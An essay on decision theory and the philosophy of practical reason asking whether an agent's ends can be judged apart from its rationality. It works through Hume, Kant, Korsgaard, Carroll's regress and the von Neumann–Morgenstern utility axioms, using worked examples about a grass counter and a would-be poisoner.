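# Whether an agent's utility function can be assessed separately from the rationality of its pursuit of that function

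## Two ways to criticise a choice

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals. Philosophers and economists usually have a person in mind, but a machine can also be an agent. We can ask what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. A common view, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume, is that only the pursuit is open to rational criticism. On this view, someone who chooses poor means or makes conflicting plans is irrational, but what he ultimately wants is just a fact about him. Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a numerical utility function, so the question becomes whether that function can be assessed separately from the rationality with which the agent pursues it. Writers on artificial intelligence ask this too, often using the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that is brilliant at a pointless task.

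### The grass counter

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is otherwise intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls was testing a definition on which a person's good depends on the plan of life that is rational for him. He accepted its implication that counting grass is good for this man, if his nature is to enjoy this and nothing else and nobody can feasibly change it. The argument takes the enjoyment as given, which leaves open whether it is irrational to want such a thing in the first place.

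We can extend Rawls's example by giving the man one free afternoon and a choice of two parks. In the first, he is certain to count 10,000 blades of grass. In the second, he has a 60% chance of being let onto the lawn, where he would count 20,000, and otherwise he counts none. He goes to the first park. Has he made a mistake?

Whether he has chosen well depends on how much each further blade matters to him. If the value of an afternoon to him is the number of blades he counts, the second park is worth 0.6 × 20,000 = 12,000 and the first only 10,000, so he has chosen badly. If the value is the square root of that number, the first park is worth √10,000 = 100 and the second 0.6 × √20,000, or about 85, so he has chosen well. In that case, the gamble is worth the same to him as a certain 7,200 blades, since the square root of 7,200 is also about 85.

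The square root describes someone for whom the second 10,000 blades add less than the first 10,000 did, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Daniel Bernoulli argued that money works the same way. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells, it makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. The result doesn't require exactly the square root. If the grass counter's utility is the number of blades raised to some positive power, the safe park is the better choice for every power below about 0.74, and the gamble is better for every power above it.

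The person walking to the first park could be pursuing one goal badly or a slightly different goal well, and a passer-by who sees only the walk cannot tell which.

He might also count every blade equally but believe, wrongly, that his chance of getting into the second park is 40%. By his estimate the gamble is then worth 8,000 blades, and any fault lies in the belief. Or he might count every blade equally, know the odds, and give extra weight to avoiding an empty afternoon. On the standard theory that is an error, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to the standard theory, lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that the theory covers all rational preferences. Calling his choice of the safe park a mistake therefore assumes a disputed view of what it means to pursue a goal well.

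### Preferences, utilities, ends and means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines *preferring* one option to another as considering the first more desirable or more choice-worthy. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains what someone chooses, while some economists treat it as nothing more than the pattern of choices itself.

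A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Order alone is not enough, however. Both versions of the grass counter would rather count more blades than fewer, and they disagree only about the gamble. An example about an umbrella in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this happens. The chance of rain is 60%. A walker gives 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. Change the three numbers to 8, 4 and 2, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, and taking it scores 4 while leaving it scores 4.4. The size of the gaps has to carry information too. A utility function in the full sense is therefore a numerical ranking of outcomes such that the agent's preferences among gambles follow the probability-weighted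 average of the numbers. That average is the *expected utility* of an act *A*:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*o* | *A*) × U(*o*)

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given the act.

Utility in this sense is not pleasure or self-interest. Rawls's man enjoys counting grass, but someone who wanted the grass counted and took no pleasure in counting it could have the same utility function, and so could someone who counted it for charity. Some agents have no utility function at all, because, as *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out, none can capture lexicographic preferences, in which even the smallest gain in one good outweighs any amount of another. The axioms of utility theory, which preferences must meet to be represented by a utility function, concern how preferences relate to one another and don't specify what a person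 should want.

An *end*, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a *means* is anything that may help to achieve an end. Philosophers use "means" broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), flicking a switch is a means to lighting a room because it causes the light, playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata because the measure is part of the sonata, and registering for a conference is a means to attending because it meets a precondition. The grass counter's mathematical work is an ordinary means, since it pays for his keep. *Instrumental rationality* is choosing suitable means to one's ends, given one's beliefs.

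It is not always clear which of a person's wants are ends. Rawls remarks that anyone who met the grass counter would first try out other hypotheses. Perhaps the man acquired an aversion to company early in life and counts grass to avoid dealing with people. The counting would then be a means to solitude, and one could criticise it without any theory of which ends are worth having, on the ground that a public park may not be a good place to be alone.

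Something is *arational* if it cannot be assessed as rational or irrational. A man's height is arational. To call the grass counter's ends arational is to claim that he is not open to rational criticism once his beliefs are in order and his means are well chosen, but not that his ends are sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* attributes a similar position to most Humeans, who see no scope for rational criticism of individual ends.

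### Coherence and substantive rationality

Opponents of that position have a different kind of criticism in mind. *Coherence* is the fitting together of an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions, whatever their content. *Structural Rationality* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a typical example of incoherence, in which someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on her bike. *Substantive rationality* is responding correctly to the reasons there are. A man who means to stake his life savings on a horse race may have attitudes that fit together perfectly well, but he has strong reasons not to do it. Those who believe in substantive rationality can also hold that there are reasons for having some ends and not others.

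The entry on instrumental rationality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a madman to separate criticism of an agent's goals from criticism of how the agent pursues them. The madman wants most of all, and for its own sake, to set off a nuclear war, and he intends to do it. He knows that the war will happen if and only if he intends to press a certain button. If he intends to press it, these attitudes cohere with one another and with everything else he wants. If he still intended to start the war and knew about the button, but did not intend to press it, he would be incoherent.

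On a desire-based theory, the madman ought to intend to press it, because an agent ought to do whatever would best satisfy his strongest present desires for things he wants for their own sake. On a value-based theory, he presumably ought not, because the ends an agent has reason to achieve depend on what is independently valuable. The theories conflict completely over the madman's end, but he is coherent on both. More generally, people who differ over whether an end is worth pursuing can still agree that it is incoherent to intend the end and not the means one believes necessary.

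Two complications in the same entry show that the contrast is not simply between judging means and judging ends. First, someone who wants a gin and tonic, and mixes the tonic with what she takes to be gin, is coherent even if the bottle holds petrol. On a theory that ties her reasons to the actual facts, she has no reason to drink the mixture, although nothing is wrong with her end. So a person can lack reason for what she does because of her circumstances as well as her goals. Second, coherence can be judged narrowly or broadly. If a man wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke, his intention to light up is coherent with his intention to smoke but not with everything he wants. Likewise, the grass counter's walk to the first park fits his intention to go there under any utility function, but whether it fits his preferences as a whole depends on which utility function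 he has.

The two kinds of criticism also require different evidence. To judge whether someone's intention to go to medical school is substantively rational, a critic needs to know what she knows about her chances, the costs, and whether she would like being a doctor. The critic needs none of this to call her incoherent if she intends to go, believes she must take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. But the critic does need to know what she intends and believes, and the passer-by in the park does not know this about the grass counter.

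Philosophers dispute the distinction. Some reserve "rationality" for coherence and discuss reasons separately, some think that coherence and responding to one's reasons are the same thing, and others try to explain one in terms of the other. Decision theory is concerned with coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "minimal account of rationality" that sets aside the questions of which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in the situation.

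### Three questions about separation

When people ask whether an agent's goals are separate from its rationality, they may be asking any of these:

- The *normative question*: can anyone rightly criticise the content of an agent's ends as irrational?
- The *possibility question*: can any level of competence exist together with any end?
- The *inference question*: can an observer determine an agent's ends and its rationality separately?

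The normative question and the possibility question are easy to confuse. For example, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) attributes to Hume the view that instrumental rationality and full information are compatible with any type of end, including ends that harm oneself or others. "Compatible" could mean that a well-informed and efficient person breaks no rule of reason by having such an end, which would answer the normative question. It could also mean that such a person might exist, which would answer the possibility question.

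Suppose the answer to the normative question is yes, and wanting a nuclear war is irrational. The madman can still find the button as easily as before. But he might not keep his goal if his abilities increased greatly, because a mind that became better at recognising reasons in general might recognise the reasons against wanting a nuclear war and change. Whether it would is the possibility question. The inference question also remains open, because a witness who is certain that nobody could rationally want a nuclear war still does not know whether the man at the console wants one or has mistaken the button for a light switch.

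Even if any level of competence can go with any end, so that a grass counter could have unlimited ability, his end might still be irrational. A first-rate mathematician may believe in astrology, and her ability does not make the belief rational. If anything, the possibility of every pairing makes it harder for an observer to infer an agent's ends, because evidence of great ability then rules out no ends, though some pairings may still be much more common than others.

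If the answer to the inference question is yes, a test could measure the man's utility function and, separately, how reliably he picks the option with the higher expected utility. The results would settle whether the walk to the first park was a mistake, but not whether counting grass is an irrational thing to want. They also would not show that every combination of the two measurements can occur, just as a doctor can measure height and weight separately even though no adult is two metres tall and weighs five kilograms.

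Such a test is hard to devise because measuring what the man wants requires an assumption about how well he chooses. The usual way to measure a utility function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is to ask about gambles. We could ask the man what chance of getting 20,000 blades he would consider just as good as a certain 10,000. If he values every blade equally, the answer should be 50%, and if he values the square root of the number of blades, it should be about 71%. But the method presumes that he judges gambles by their expected utility. A man who values every blade equally but loses his nerve when he risks getting nothing might also answer 71%.

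If a preference just is a pattern of choices, as one might reply, then there is nothing further to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason notes that if behaviour alone fixes what an agent prefers, one can interpret almost anything he does as an attempt to maximise expected utility. Maximising expected utility then no longer serves as a standard, because nobody could fail to do it. On that view, the inference question does bear on what one can criticise, but the pursuit of ends is as hard to criticise as the ends themselves.

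## Hume's claim that no end is contrary to reason, and the Kantian reply

The claim that ends are arational is usually called Humean, and its best-known opponent is Immanuel Kant. To see where they differ, suppose a man intends to poison a colleague. He believes he can do it only by buying the poison this afternoon from the one shop that sells it, but he stays at home. Most of us would find fault with him both for wanting something terrible and for doing nothing to bring it about. Taken literally, Hume's argument implies that neither is a fault of reason.

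### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone can never motivate an action or oppose a passion in directing the will. His "passions" include desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger.

Hume held that reason either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or infers causes and effects from experience. Neither moves anyone to act on its own. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and knowledge of causes moves us only if we already care about one of the things it connects. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, it attracts or repels us, and the feeling spreads to whatever we discover to be its cause or effect. Reasoning finds the connection, but the impulse comes from the expected pleasure or pain. A pharmacist and a poisoner may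 both know that arsenic kills, but the fact motivates only the poisoner, who wants someone dead.

Hume inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back, because only a contrary impulse can do that. If reason could supply such an impulse, it could also produce an action by itself, which he had just ruled out. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". If the man hesitates at the door of the shop, on Hume's account another passion has stopped him. It may be a calm one, such as benevolence, which people mistake for reason because it disturbs the mind so little.

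Hume then gave a separate argument, which bears more directly on whether an end can be irrational:

1. To be contrary to reason is to be contrary to truth.
2. Only something that represents the world can be contrary to truth.
3. Passions represent nothing.
4. So no passion is contrary to reason.

To support the third step, Hume called a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is simply there in a person and is not a copy of anything else. He wrote that his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall.

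Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false supposition, as when the poisoner hates his colleague for a theft that never took place. Or the poisoner may choose means that won't achieve his end, such as a powder that is in fact harmless. Even then, Hume said, strictly speaking only the judgement is unreasonable. He expected the passion to disappear with the mistake, as a longing for a fruit ends when one learns that it tastes bad. But if the poisoner has made neither mistake, the understanding can neither justify nor condemn what he wants. Hume held that someone could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. The same is true of someone who chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger a trivial discomfort, or who prefers what he admits to be his lesser good.

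The third step is doubtful as Hume stated it, because the man's wish is about his colleague in a way that his height is not. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in the *Introduction* to *Ethics and Practical Reason*, explain that modern followers of Hume take the point to be that a desire aims at a goal and a belief aims at the truth. If the colleague is alive, a belief that she is dead is mistaken, but a wish that she were dead is only unfulfilled. On this reading, passions can represent something, as long as they are not claims about how things are.

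The first step is harder to defend. Cullity and Gaut object that confining reason to the pursuit of truth assumes what is at issue, since Hume's opponents believe intentions have rational standards too. Passions also yield to reason less reliably than Hume supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason gives the example of fear, which is irrational if the person knows that what he fears is harmless. Hume would have to say either that such fear never survives this knowledge or that nothing is wrong with it when it does.

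### Whether Hume thought anyone must take the means

The argument so far concerns the poisoner's end, but his staying at home raises a different problem. He has no false beliefs about it, since he knows what the poison does, where to buy it, and that he must go today. If a passion, a choice or an action can be criticized only when it involves a false belief, then neither his wish nor his inaction can be criticized.

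John Broome gives a similar example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A hotel guest intends to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the window is his only escape, but he sits on the sill singing happily until the flames reach him. This looks like a clear failure of instrumental rationality without any error of fact. By contrast, a poisoner who buys sugar from a dishonest shopkeeper, thinking it is poison, is mistaken but coherent, like the drinker who took petrol for gin. Hume would find something unreasonable in this poisoner but not in the one who stays at home, whereas a norm of taking the means to one's ends would imply the reverse.

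For this reason, several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram, read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason, who thought that beliefs, but not desires, intentions or actions, can meet or fail rational standards. Kieran Setiya has disputed this reading. Cullity and Gaut accept it, and conclude that Hume does not hold the view named after him. The usual "neo-Humean" thinks that a person has reason to do what serves his desires, whereas on this reading Hume thinks that there are no reasons for action, in the sense of considerations that justify it.

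Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, defends the older reading. Piper attributes to Hume a positive thesis, that rationality consists in finding the most efficient means to whatever one finally desires, and a negative thesis, that it includes no test for final desires themselves. Other scholars had looked for such a test in Hume's remarks on the calm passions and on the "steady and general view" that corrects for personal bias. Piper argues that the texts don't support these readings and that Hume meant what he wrote. Piper sees this as a weakness in Hume's view. Rawls's grass counter and someone who spends his evenings howling at the moon both strike Piper as patently irrational, but the negative thesis leaves no way to explain why.

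Piper's evidence does more to settle the dispute about final ends than the dispute about means. In the passages Piper quotes, Hume describes reason as discovering the causes that lead to what we want. The poisoner has made that discovery, but whether he is irrational if he doesn't act on it is a separate question. Finlay points out in *Against All Reason* that Hume's general position commits him to saying the poisoner is not irrational. Hume argued later in the *Treatise* that "passions, volitions, and actions" are neither true nor false, and so cannot be contrary to reason. Finlay knows of no place where Hume explicitly applies this argument to someone who neglects the means, but it applies straightforwardly. Hampton thought the resulting view defied common sense, and Nicholas Sturgeon found it hard to believe that Hume took it seriously. Finlay thinks it is correct, and calls the supposed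 norm of taking the means "a mere phantasm of our confusion".

A Humean who says that the poisoner's end is beyond criticism, but that the poisoner ought at least to take the means to it, has accepted a norm for actions that Hume's argument does not support. The Humean needs some other account of why that norm binds when norms for ends do not.

### Kant's two kinds of imperative

Kant, in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that there are norms of both sorts. A *hypothetical imperative* presents an action as a means to something else that one wills. An example is "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test," which no longer applies to someone who gives up on law school. A *categorical imperative* presents an action as necessary in itself. "If someone is drowning nearby, help" applies to a bystander regardless of what he wants.

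Kant thought that a single supreme categorical imperative requires people to act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the rule under which a person wills his action, such as "I will poison those who get in my way". Kant thought that a maxim that fails this test is contrary to morality and therefore to reason. So for him the poisoner's end is irrational even if the poisoner has every fact right.

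Kant's examples include a doctor and a poisoner. Each is incoherent in the same way if he wills his end, a cure or a killing, but does not intend the means he believes necessary for it. Kant found this easy to explain. Whoever wills an end, he wrote, also wills the indispensable means that lie in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. "Wills" is stronger than "wants" here, since a person can want an expensive car and coherently refuse the job that would pay for it. The qualification about reason's influence is necessary because, if willing the end always brought willing the means, nobody could break a hypothetical imperative and there would be no point in issuing one.

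Kant's interpreters disagree about what a hypothetical imperative requires. On a *narrow-scope* reading, if the man wills his colleague's death, he must will the purchase of the poison. But the categorical imperative forbids the purchase, so he would be rationally required both to buy the poison and not to buy it. On a *wide-scope* reading, he must either will the purchase or give up willing her death, so he can satisfy both imperatives by giving up the plan. But the wide-scope requirement applies to every rational agent, whatever his ends are, which makes it hard to reconcile with Kant's contrast between hypothetical and categorical imperatives.

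Finlay reaches the wide-scope version differently, starting from the simple rule that one ought to take the means to what one desires. Suppose someone intends to give his wife a sapphire ring, then finds that he could get one only by stealing it. The reasonable response is to give up that end, so the rule has to allow him to do so. The rule also has to concern what a person wills rather than what he desires, because someone who values world peace, but believes he could secure it only by slaughtering half the world's population, does not have to stop valuing it.

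Rationalists also argue that the poisoner must take the means or drop the end whether or not he wants to be consistent. Cullity and Gaut say that the norm itself binds categorically, even if the reasons it supplies depend on a person's ends. Hampton and others have argued that a Humean who accepts this one command of reason has no principled ground for doubting that there are others. This is a challenge for Humeans to explain why they accept one command and doubt the rest, but it does not yet prove that there are any standards for ends.

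### Korsgaard's argument that the norm cannot stand alone

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued for the stronger claim that a norm for means can bind us only if reason also demands that we have certain ends. Most philosophers think the requirement to take the means is uncontroversial and ask only whether reason requires anything more, but she asked what makes that requirement binding. If she is right, it is incoherent to hold that reason requires us to take the means to our ends but does not require us to have any particular ends.

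Part of her case is that Humeans cannot explain how the instrumental principle guides anyone. Suppose the poisoner's end is whatever he most wants at the moment. This morning he most wanted his colleague dead. This afternoon he most wants to stay on the sofa, so that has become his end, and he is pursuing it flawlessly. However he behaves, he never fails to take the means to his end, because every lapse is also a change of end. To call him irrational, we need a sense in which he still has the end of killing her while a stronger desire keeps him at home.

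Korsgaard argues that a person has an end because he wills it, and that willing an end commits him to bringing it about and to taking the means. A man who wills a killing but stays on the sofa fails to live up to that commitment, whereas a man whose desire to kill is outweighed by another desire need not have broken any. Korsgaard also argues that nobody can will an end without thinking that it is good in some sense and that there is a reason to pursue it. So anyone subject to the norm of taking the means to his ends has already made a judgement about those ends.

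A poisoner who believes that his colleague deserves to die judges his end worth pursuing, though he may judge badly, and an observer can find him incoherent without asking whether she deserves it. If Korsgaard's argument requires only that he *think* he has a reason, it limits what it is to have an end but not what the end can be. If there must really *be* a reason for this particular end, then the poisoner, who has none, breaks no requirement by not pursuing it, and Kant's comparison with the doctor fails. Korsgaard's stated conclusion falls between these two readings, since it says that there must be some required ends but not that the poisoner's is one of them. To reach it from what the poisoner thinks, she must also claim that such judgements can be right or wrong by some standard. She bases the standard on autonomy, the agent's capacity to govern himself, and holds that the principles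 of practical reason are built into being an agent at all, which a Humean has no reason to grant in advance.

It is also doubtful that willing an end involves judging it good. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that rational agency involves a capacity for choice beyond belief and desire. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that a person can pursue an end while seeing nothing good in it. If the poisoner came to think the killing pointless and wrong but couldn't let the plan go, he could still be efficient or hopeless at carrying it out, and the difference would be one of instrumental rationality. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because Korsgaard's link between means and ends depends on the agent seeing the end as good.

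Korsgaard gave a second explanation of the instrumental norm's authority. She argued that if timidity, idleness or depression always stops a person from pursuing his ends, then he is merely controlled by one desire after another, and there is no agent distinct from those desires. Critics reply that this covers only chronic cases. If a man carries out all his other plans but fails once to buy poison, the lapse does not threaten his agency, yet he is still incoherent when he fails. Scholars also dispute whether Kant would have agreed with her. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that by tracing hypothetical and categorical imperatives to the same source, she confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of morality.

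### Lewis Carroll's regress

A Humean who wants to treat the norm for means as special can appeal to a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In it, Achilles tries to persuade a Tortoise that two sides of a triangle are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that the two sides are equal to the same thing, but he does not accept the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the first two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts that as well and still won't draw the conclusion. Adding more premises doesn't help, because he doesn't apply the rule that leads from premises to conclusions.

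The poisoner can behave like the Tortoise. He has an end and knows the necessary means, but he neither intends the means nor drops the end. Suppose we persuade him to adopt the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires. He doesn't take the means to his ends, so he won't take the means to this one either, and he will then be neglecting two ends.

In *Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives* (2001), Dreier concluded that the means-end norm has a special status because a person must accept it to be open to reasons at all. We can give someone a reason by showing him that an action serves something he wants, but this is useless if he never reasons from ends to means. Someone indifferent to morality, by contrast, can still respond to other kinds of reasons. This gives Humeans the principled difference between the means-end norm and moral norms that Hampton said they lacked.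 Dreier went further and concluded that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental.

The further conclusion doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person may need a disposition in order to have any reasons, without that disposition determining what his reasons are. In Carroll's original case, the Tortoise may well have a reason to believe that the two sides are equal, because he has good evidence for it, even though he will never draw the inference. Likewise, the poisoner might have a reason to leave his colleague alone that doesn't depend on what he wants.

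Other philosophers have used the regress for different purposes. Peter Railton used it to answer a sceptic who asks why he should comply with practical rationality, arguing that the sceptic's commitment to it cannot be just another of his ends. Korsgaard later used it against realists, who hold that there are independent facts about what we ought to do, since the poisoner could accept any number of such facts and apply none of them. The regress itself supports Railton's premise. A disposition to take the means is not one more thing an agent wants, and adding "being instrumentally rational" to the poisoner's ends would not get him to the shop. To that extent, an agent's ends and its competence in pursuing them are different kinds of thing.

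### The norm as a requirement of coherence

The other main reply to Korsgaard is that the norm concerns a combination of attitudes, not reasons for the end. It prohibits intending the killing and believing that it will happen only if one now intends to buy the poison, while not intending to buy it. On the wide-scope version, which Broome and others defend, the man must change at least one of the three, and the norm does not determine which. This avoids a problem that philosophers call *bootstrapping*. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that to do so he must intend to kill his rival. It would be absurd if merely intending to stay in power made it true that he ought to intend the murder. On the wide-scope version it does not, because he can instead give up his intention to stay in power.

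If this is right, a Humean can call the poisoner incoherent without criticising his end. Such a Humean holds that no single end is irrational but that some combinations of attitudes are, which is close to what Broome calls moderate Humeanism.

This raises a new form of Korsgaard's question. If the norm gives the man no reason to buy the poison, what reason does he have to be coherent? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers. Jonathan Way's is that a person who intends an end without intending the means wastes attention on a plan that won't succeed. Michael Bratman argues that we have reason to govern ourselves and that incoherence is a failure to do so. Joseph Raz thinks that coherence is a sign that someone's rational capacities are working properly, but that their working properly on a particular occasion need not be valuable. It has no value, for example, if the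 man cannot give up his intention to kill his boss.

Niko Kolodny suggests that the norm only appears to give reasons. When we tell someone he is being incoherent, we are pointing out a change he already has reason to make, in his own view. The encyclopedia tests this with a woman who knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes necessary for the killing. By her own judgement of her reasons, she has made the wrong change, yet it seems she has met some requirement she was breaking before.

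John Brunero's proposal explains her case better. If her belief about the coffee is true, her intention to kill will fail unless she also intends to poison it. Forming the intention to poison it removes that guarantee of failure. This is an improvement relative to her end, and we can recognize it without judging whether the end is worth having. But the proposal describes how her attitudes affect her success, and a Kantian can fairly ask why this amounts to a requirement on her.

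The norm also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A dentist who believes that pulling a tooth will cause pain does not have to intend the pain, because the tooth will come out without her intending it. If the poisoner believes he can just as well decide on Thursday to buy the poison, he is not incoherent for having no intention on Monday to buy it. Sylvan argues in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that philosophers also describe too much reasoning in terms of means. When someone knocks before entering a housemate's room, knocking is itself an act of respecting her privacy rather than a means to respecting it.

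And the norm covers only means that the agent believes necessary. If the poisoner thinks that any of three poisons would do, he must intend to get one of them or abandon the plan. He could choose the one least likely to work, for no reason, and still comply. Finlay concedes that taking an inferior means without good reason is arguably irrational too. To criticise that choice, we would need to compare the poisons by their chances of success and by how much they would interfere with other things he wants.

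## Utility theory makes coherence a condition of having a utility function, 1926 to 1965

A man choosing between three poisons has to weigh the chance of killing his colleague against the risk of prison and whatever else he cares about. Between 1926 and 1965, a few mathematicians, economists and philosophers worked out how to do this with numbers. They started from an agent's preferences, rather than assuming that he already has a utility function and asking how well he maximises it. They proved that if his preferences fit together in certain ways, some utility function reproduces them. An agent whose preferences don't fit together has no utility function.

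### From preferences to numbers

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, made the first attempt in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. What someone will pay for a bet depends on how much he wants the prize and how likely he thinks he is to win it, so we seem to need to know one to measure the other. Ramsey avoided this problem by using an *ethically neutral* proposition, one whose truth does not in itself matter to the person.

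Suppose a drinker prefers wine to water and doesn't care how a coin lands. If he is indifferent between getting wine on heads and water on tails, and getting water on heads and wine on tails, Ramsey would infer that he thinks heads and tails equally likely. We can then use the coin to measure his desires. If tea for certain is as good to him as tossing for wine or water, tea lies halfway between them, and we can assign 0 to water, 5 to tea and 10 to wine. These values let us measure his other beliefs. If a bet that pays wine when it rains and water otherwise is as good to him as something worth 2.5, he thinks the chance of rain is 25%. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and points out that the system relies heavily on the existence of ethically neutral propositions.

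John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern avoided Ramsey's problem in the 1940s by taking the probabilities as given, as they are for dice. They considered preferences among *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists their four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
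- *Transitivity*: if he finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, he finds X at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if he strictly prefers X to Y, he also strictly prefers a chance *p* of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. This holds for every Z and every *p* between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if he strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

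According to the theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks lotteries by expected utility as he does. Continuity guarantees that he finds any outcome between the best and the worst exactly as good as some lottery between those two. The probability of the best outcome in that lottery can serve as the intermediate outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a larger lottery with its equivalent lottery between the best and the worst. The larger lottery therefore reduces to a single probability of the best outcome, which is its expected utility.

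The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, like a temperature scale. If U represents the agent's preferences, so does *a*U + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. We can therefore say that the step from water to tea matters as much to the drinker as the step from tea to wine, but not that he wants wine twice as much as tea.

*Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay defending the axioms, illustrates independence with a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that the host has to leave and sends you a book instead, however you bet. If you would bet on heads when the game was certain to go ahead, you should still bet on heads, because your bet does not affect whether you get the book.

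Continuity is harder to accept. It implies that someone who prefers $50 to $40 would accept some tiny risk of dying today to get the larger sum. The essay points out that people do this whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10, but it does not defend continuity, as it does the other axioms, as a requirement on every coherent plan. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, also claims to have compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

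Three choices are enough to put the poisoner's main outcomes on one scale. Give 100 to the best of them, in which his colleague dies and he stays free, and 0 to the worst, in which she lives and he goes to prison. These two numbers are arbitrary, since the scale has no natural zero or unit. Then ask him what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be just as good as each of three other outcomes:

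| Outcome for certain | Equally good chance of the best outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves the firm alive, and he stays free | 85% | 85 |
| She stays at the firm, and he stays free | 60% | 60 |
| She dies, and he goes to prison | 30% | 30 |

Suppose a fast poison has a 90% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of sending him to prison, whether or not it works. Its expected utility is 0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 61.5. A slow poison has only a 60% chance of killing her, but the risk of prison is 10%, so its expected utility is 0.54 × 100 + 0.06 × 30 + 0.36 × 60 + 0.04 × 0 = 77.4. Doing nothing is worth 60. The slow poison is therefore the best option for him, even though it is less likely to work than the fast one.

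But if a recruiter has an 80% chance of luring her to another firm, hiring the recruiter is worth 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80, ignoring the fee. We can therefore say that murder is a mistake given the poisoner's own utilities, without judging whether it is irrational to want her dead.

### Agents without a utility function

We now give him a fourth choice, between leaving things as they are and a gamble in which he kills her and either stays free or goes to prison. We ask what chance of staying free would make the two equally good to him. On the scale above, the answer has to be 3/7, or about 43%, because 3/7 × 100 + 4/7 × 30 = 60. If he says 70%, he is treating a gamble worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 = 79 as equal to an outcome worth 60, so no utility function fits all his answers.

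If he has a utility function and made a mistake in applying it, his answers don't show where the mistake is. If we discard the fourth answer, we get the scale we started with. If we instead discard his answer about leaving things as they are, that outcome is worth 79 rather than 60. If we discard his answer about killing her and going to prison, that outcome is worth about −33 rather than 30. The fast poison is slightly better than doing nothing on the original scale but much worse on the other two, so if he uses it, his preferences don't determine whether he has chosen well. An economist could treat some of his answers as noise and fit a function to the rest, but the economist would then be supplying the rule for which answers are errors.

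A coherent agent's preferences among lotteries maximise expected utility automatically, because we chose the utility function to reproduce them. Suppose the grass counter avoids gambles that could leave him with no blades to count for an afternoon. If his preferences fit the axioms, he has a curved utility function, and his caution is consistent with maximising expected utility. If they don't fit, he has no utility function. To call him a bad gambler, we need a measure of how much blades matter to him that does not come from his gambles.

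A coherent agent can still go wrong in two ways. He may misjudge which lottery an action amounts to. For example, a chess novice and a grandmaster may both want only to win, but differ over which move gives the better chance. He may also choose against his own preferences, if we take preferences to be judgements and not just patterns of choice. So the theorem allows us to assess an agent's knowledge and skill separately from his ends, but not his coherence separately from his utility function, since he must be coherent to have one.

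The axioms don't restrict what an agent values. If we assign any numbers to outcomes and rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers, the ranking will satisfy all four axioms. For example, assigning 1 to the destruction of the whole world and 0 to a scratched finger gives a valid utility function for the preference that Hume said was not contrary to reason.

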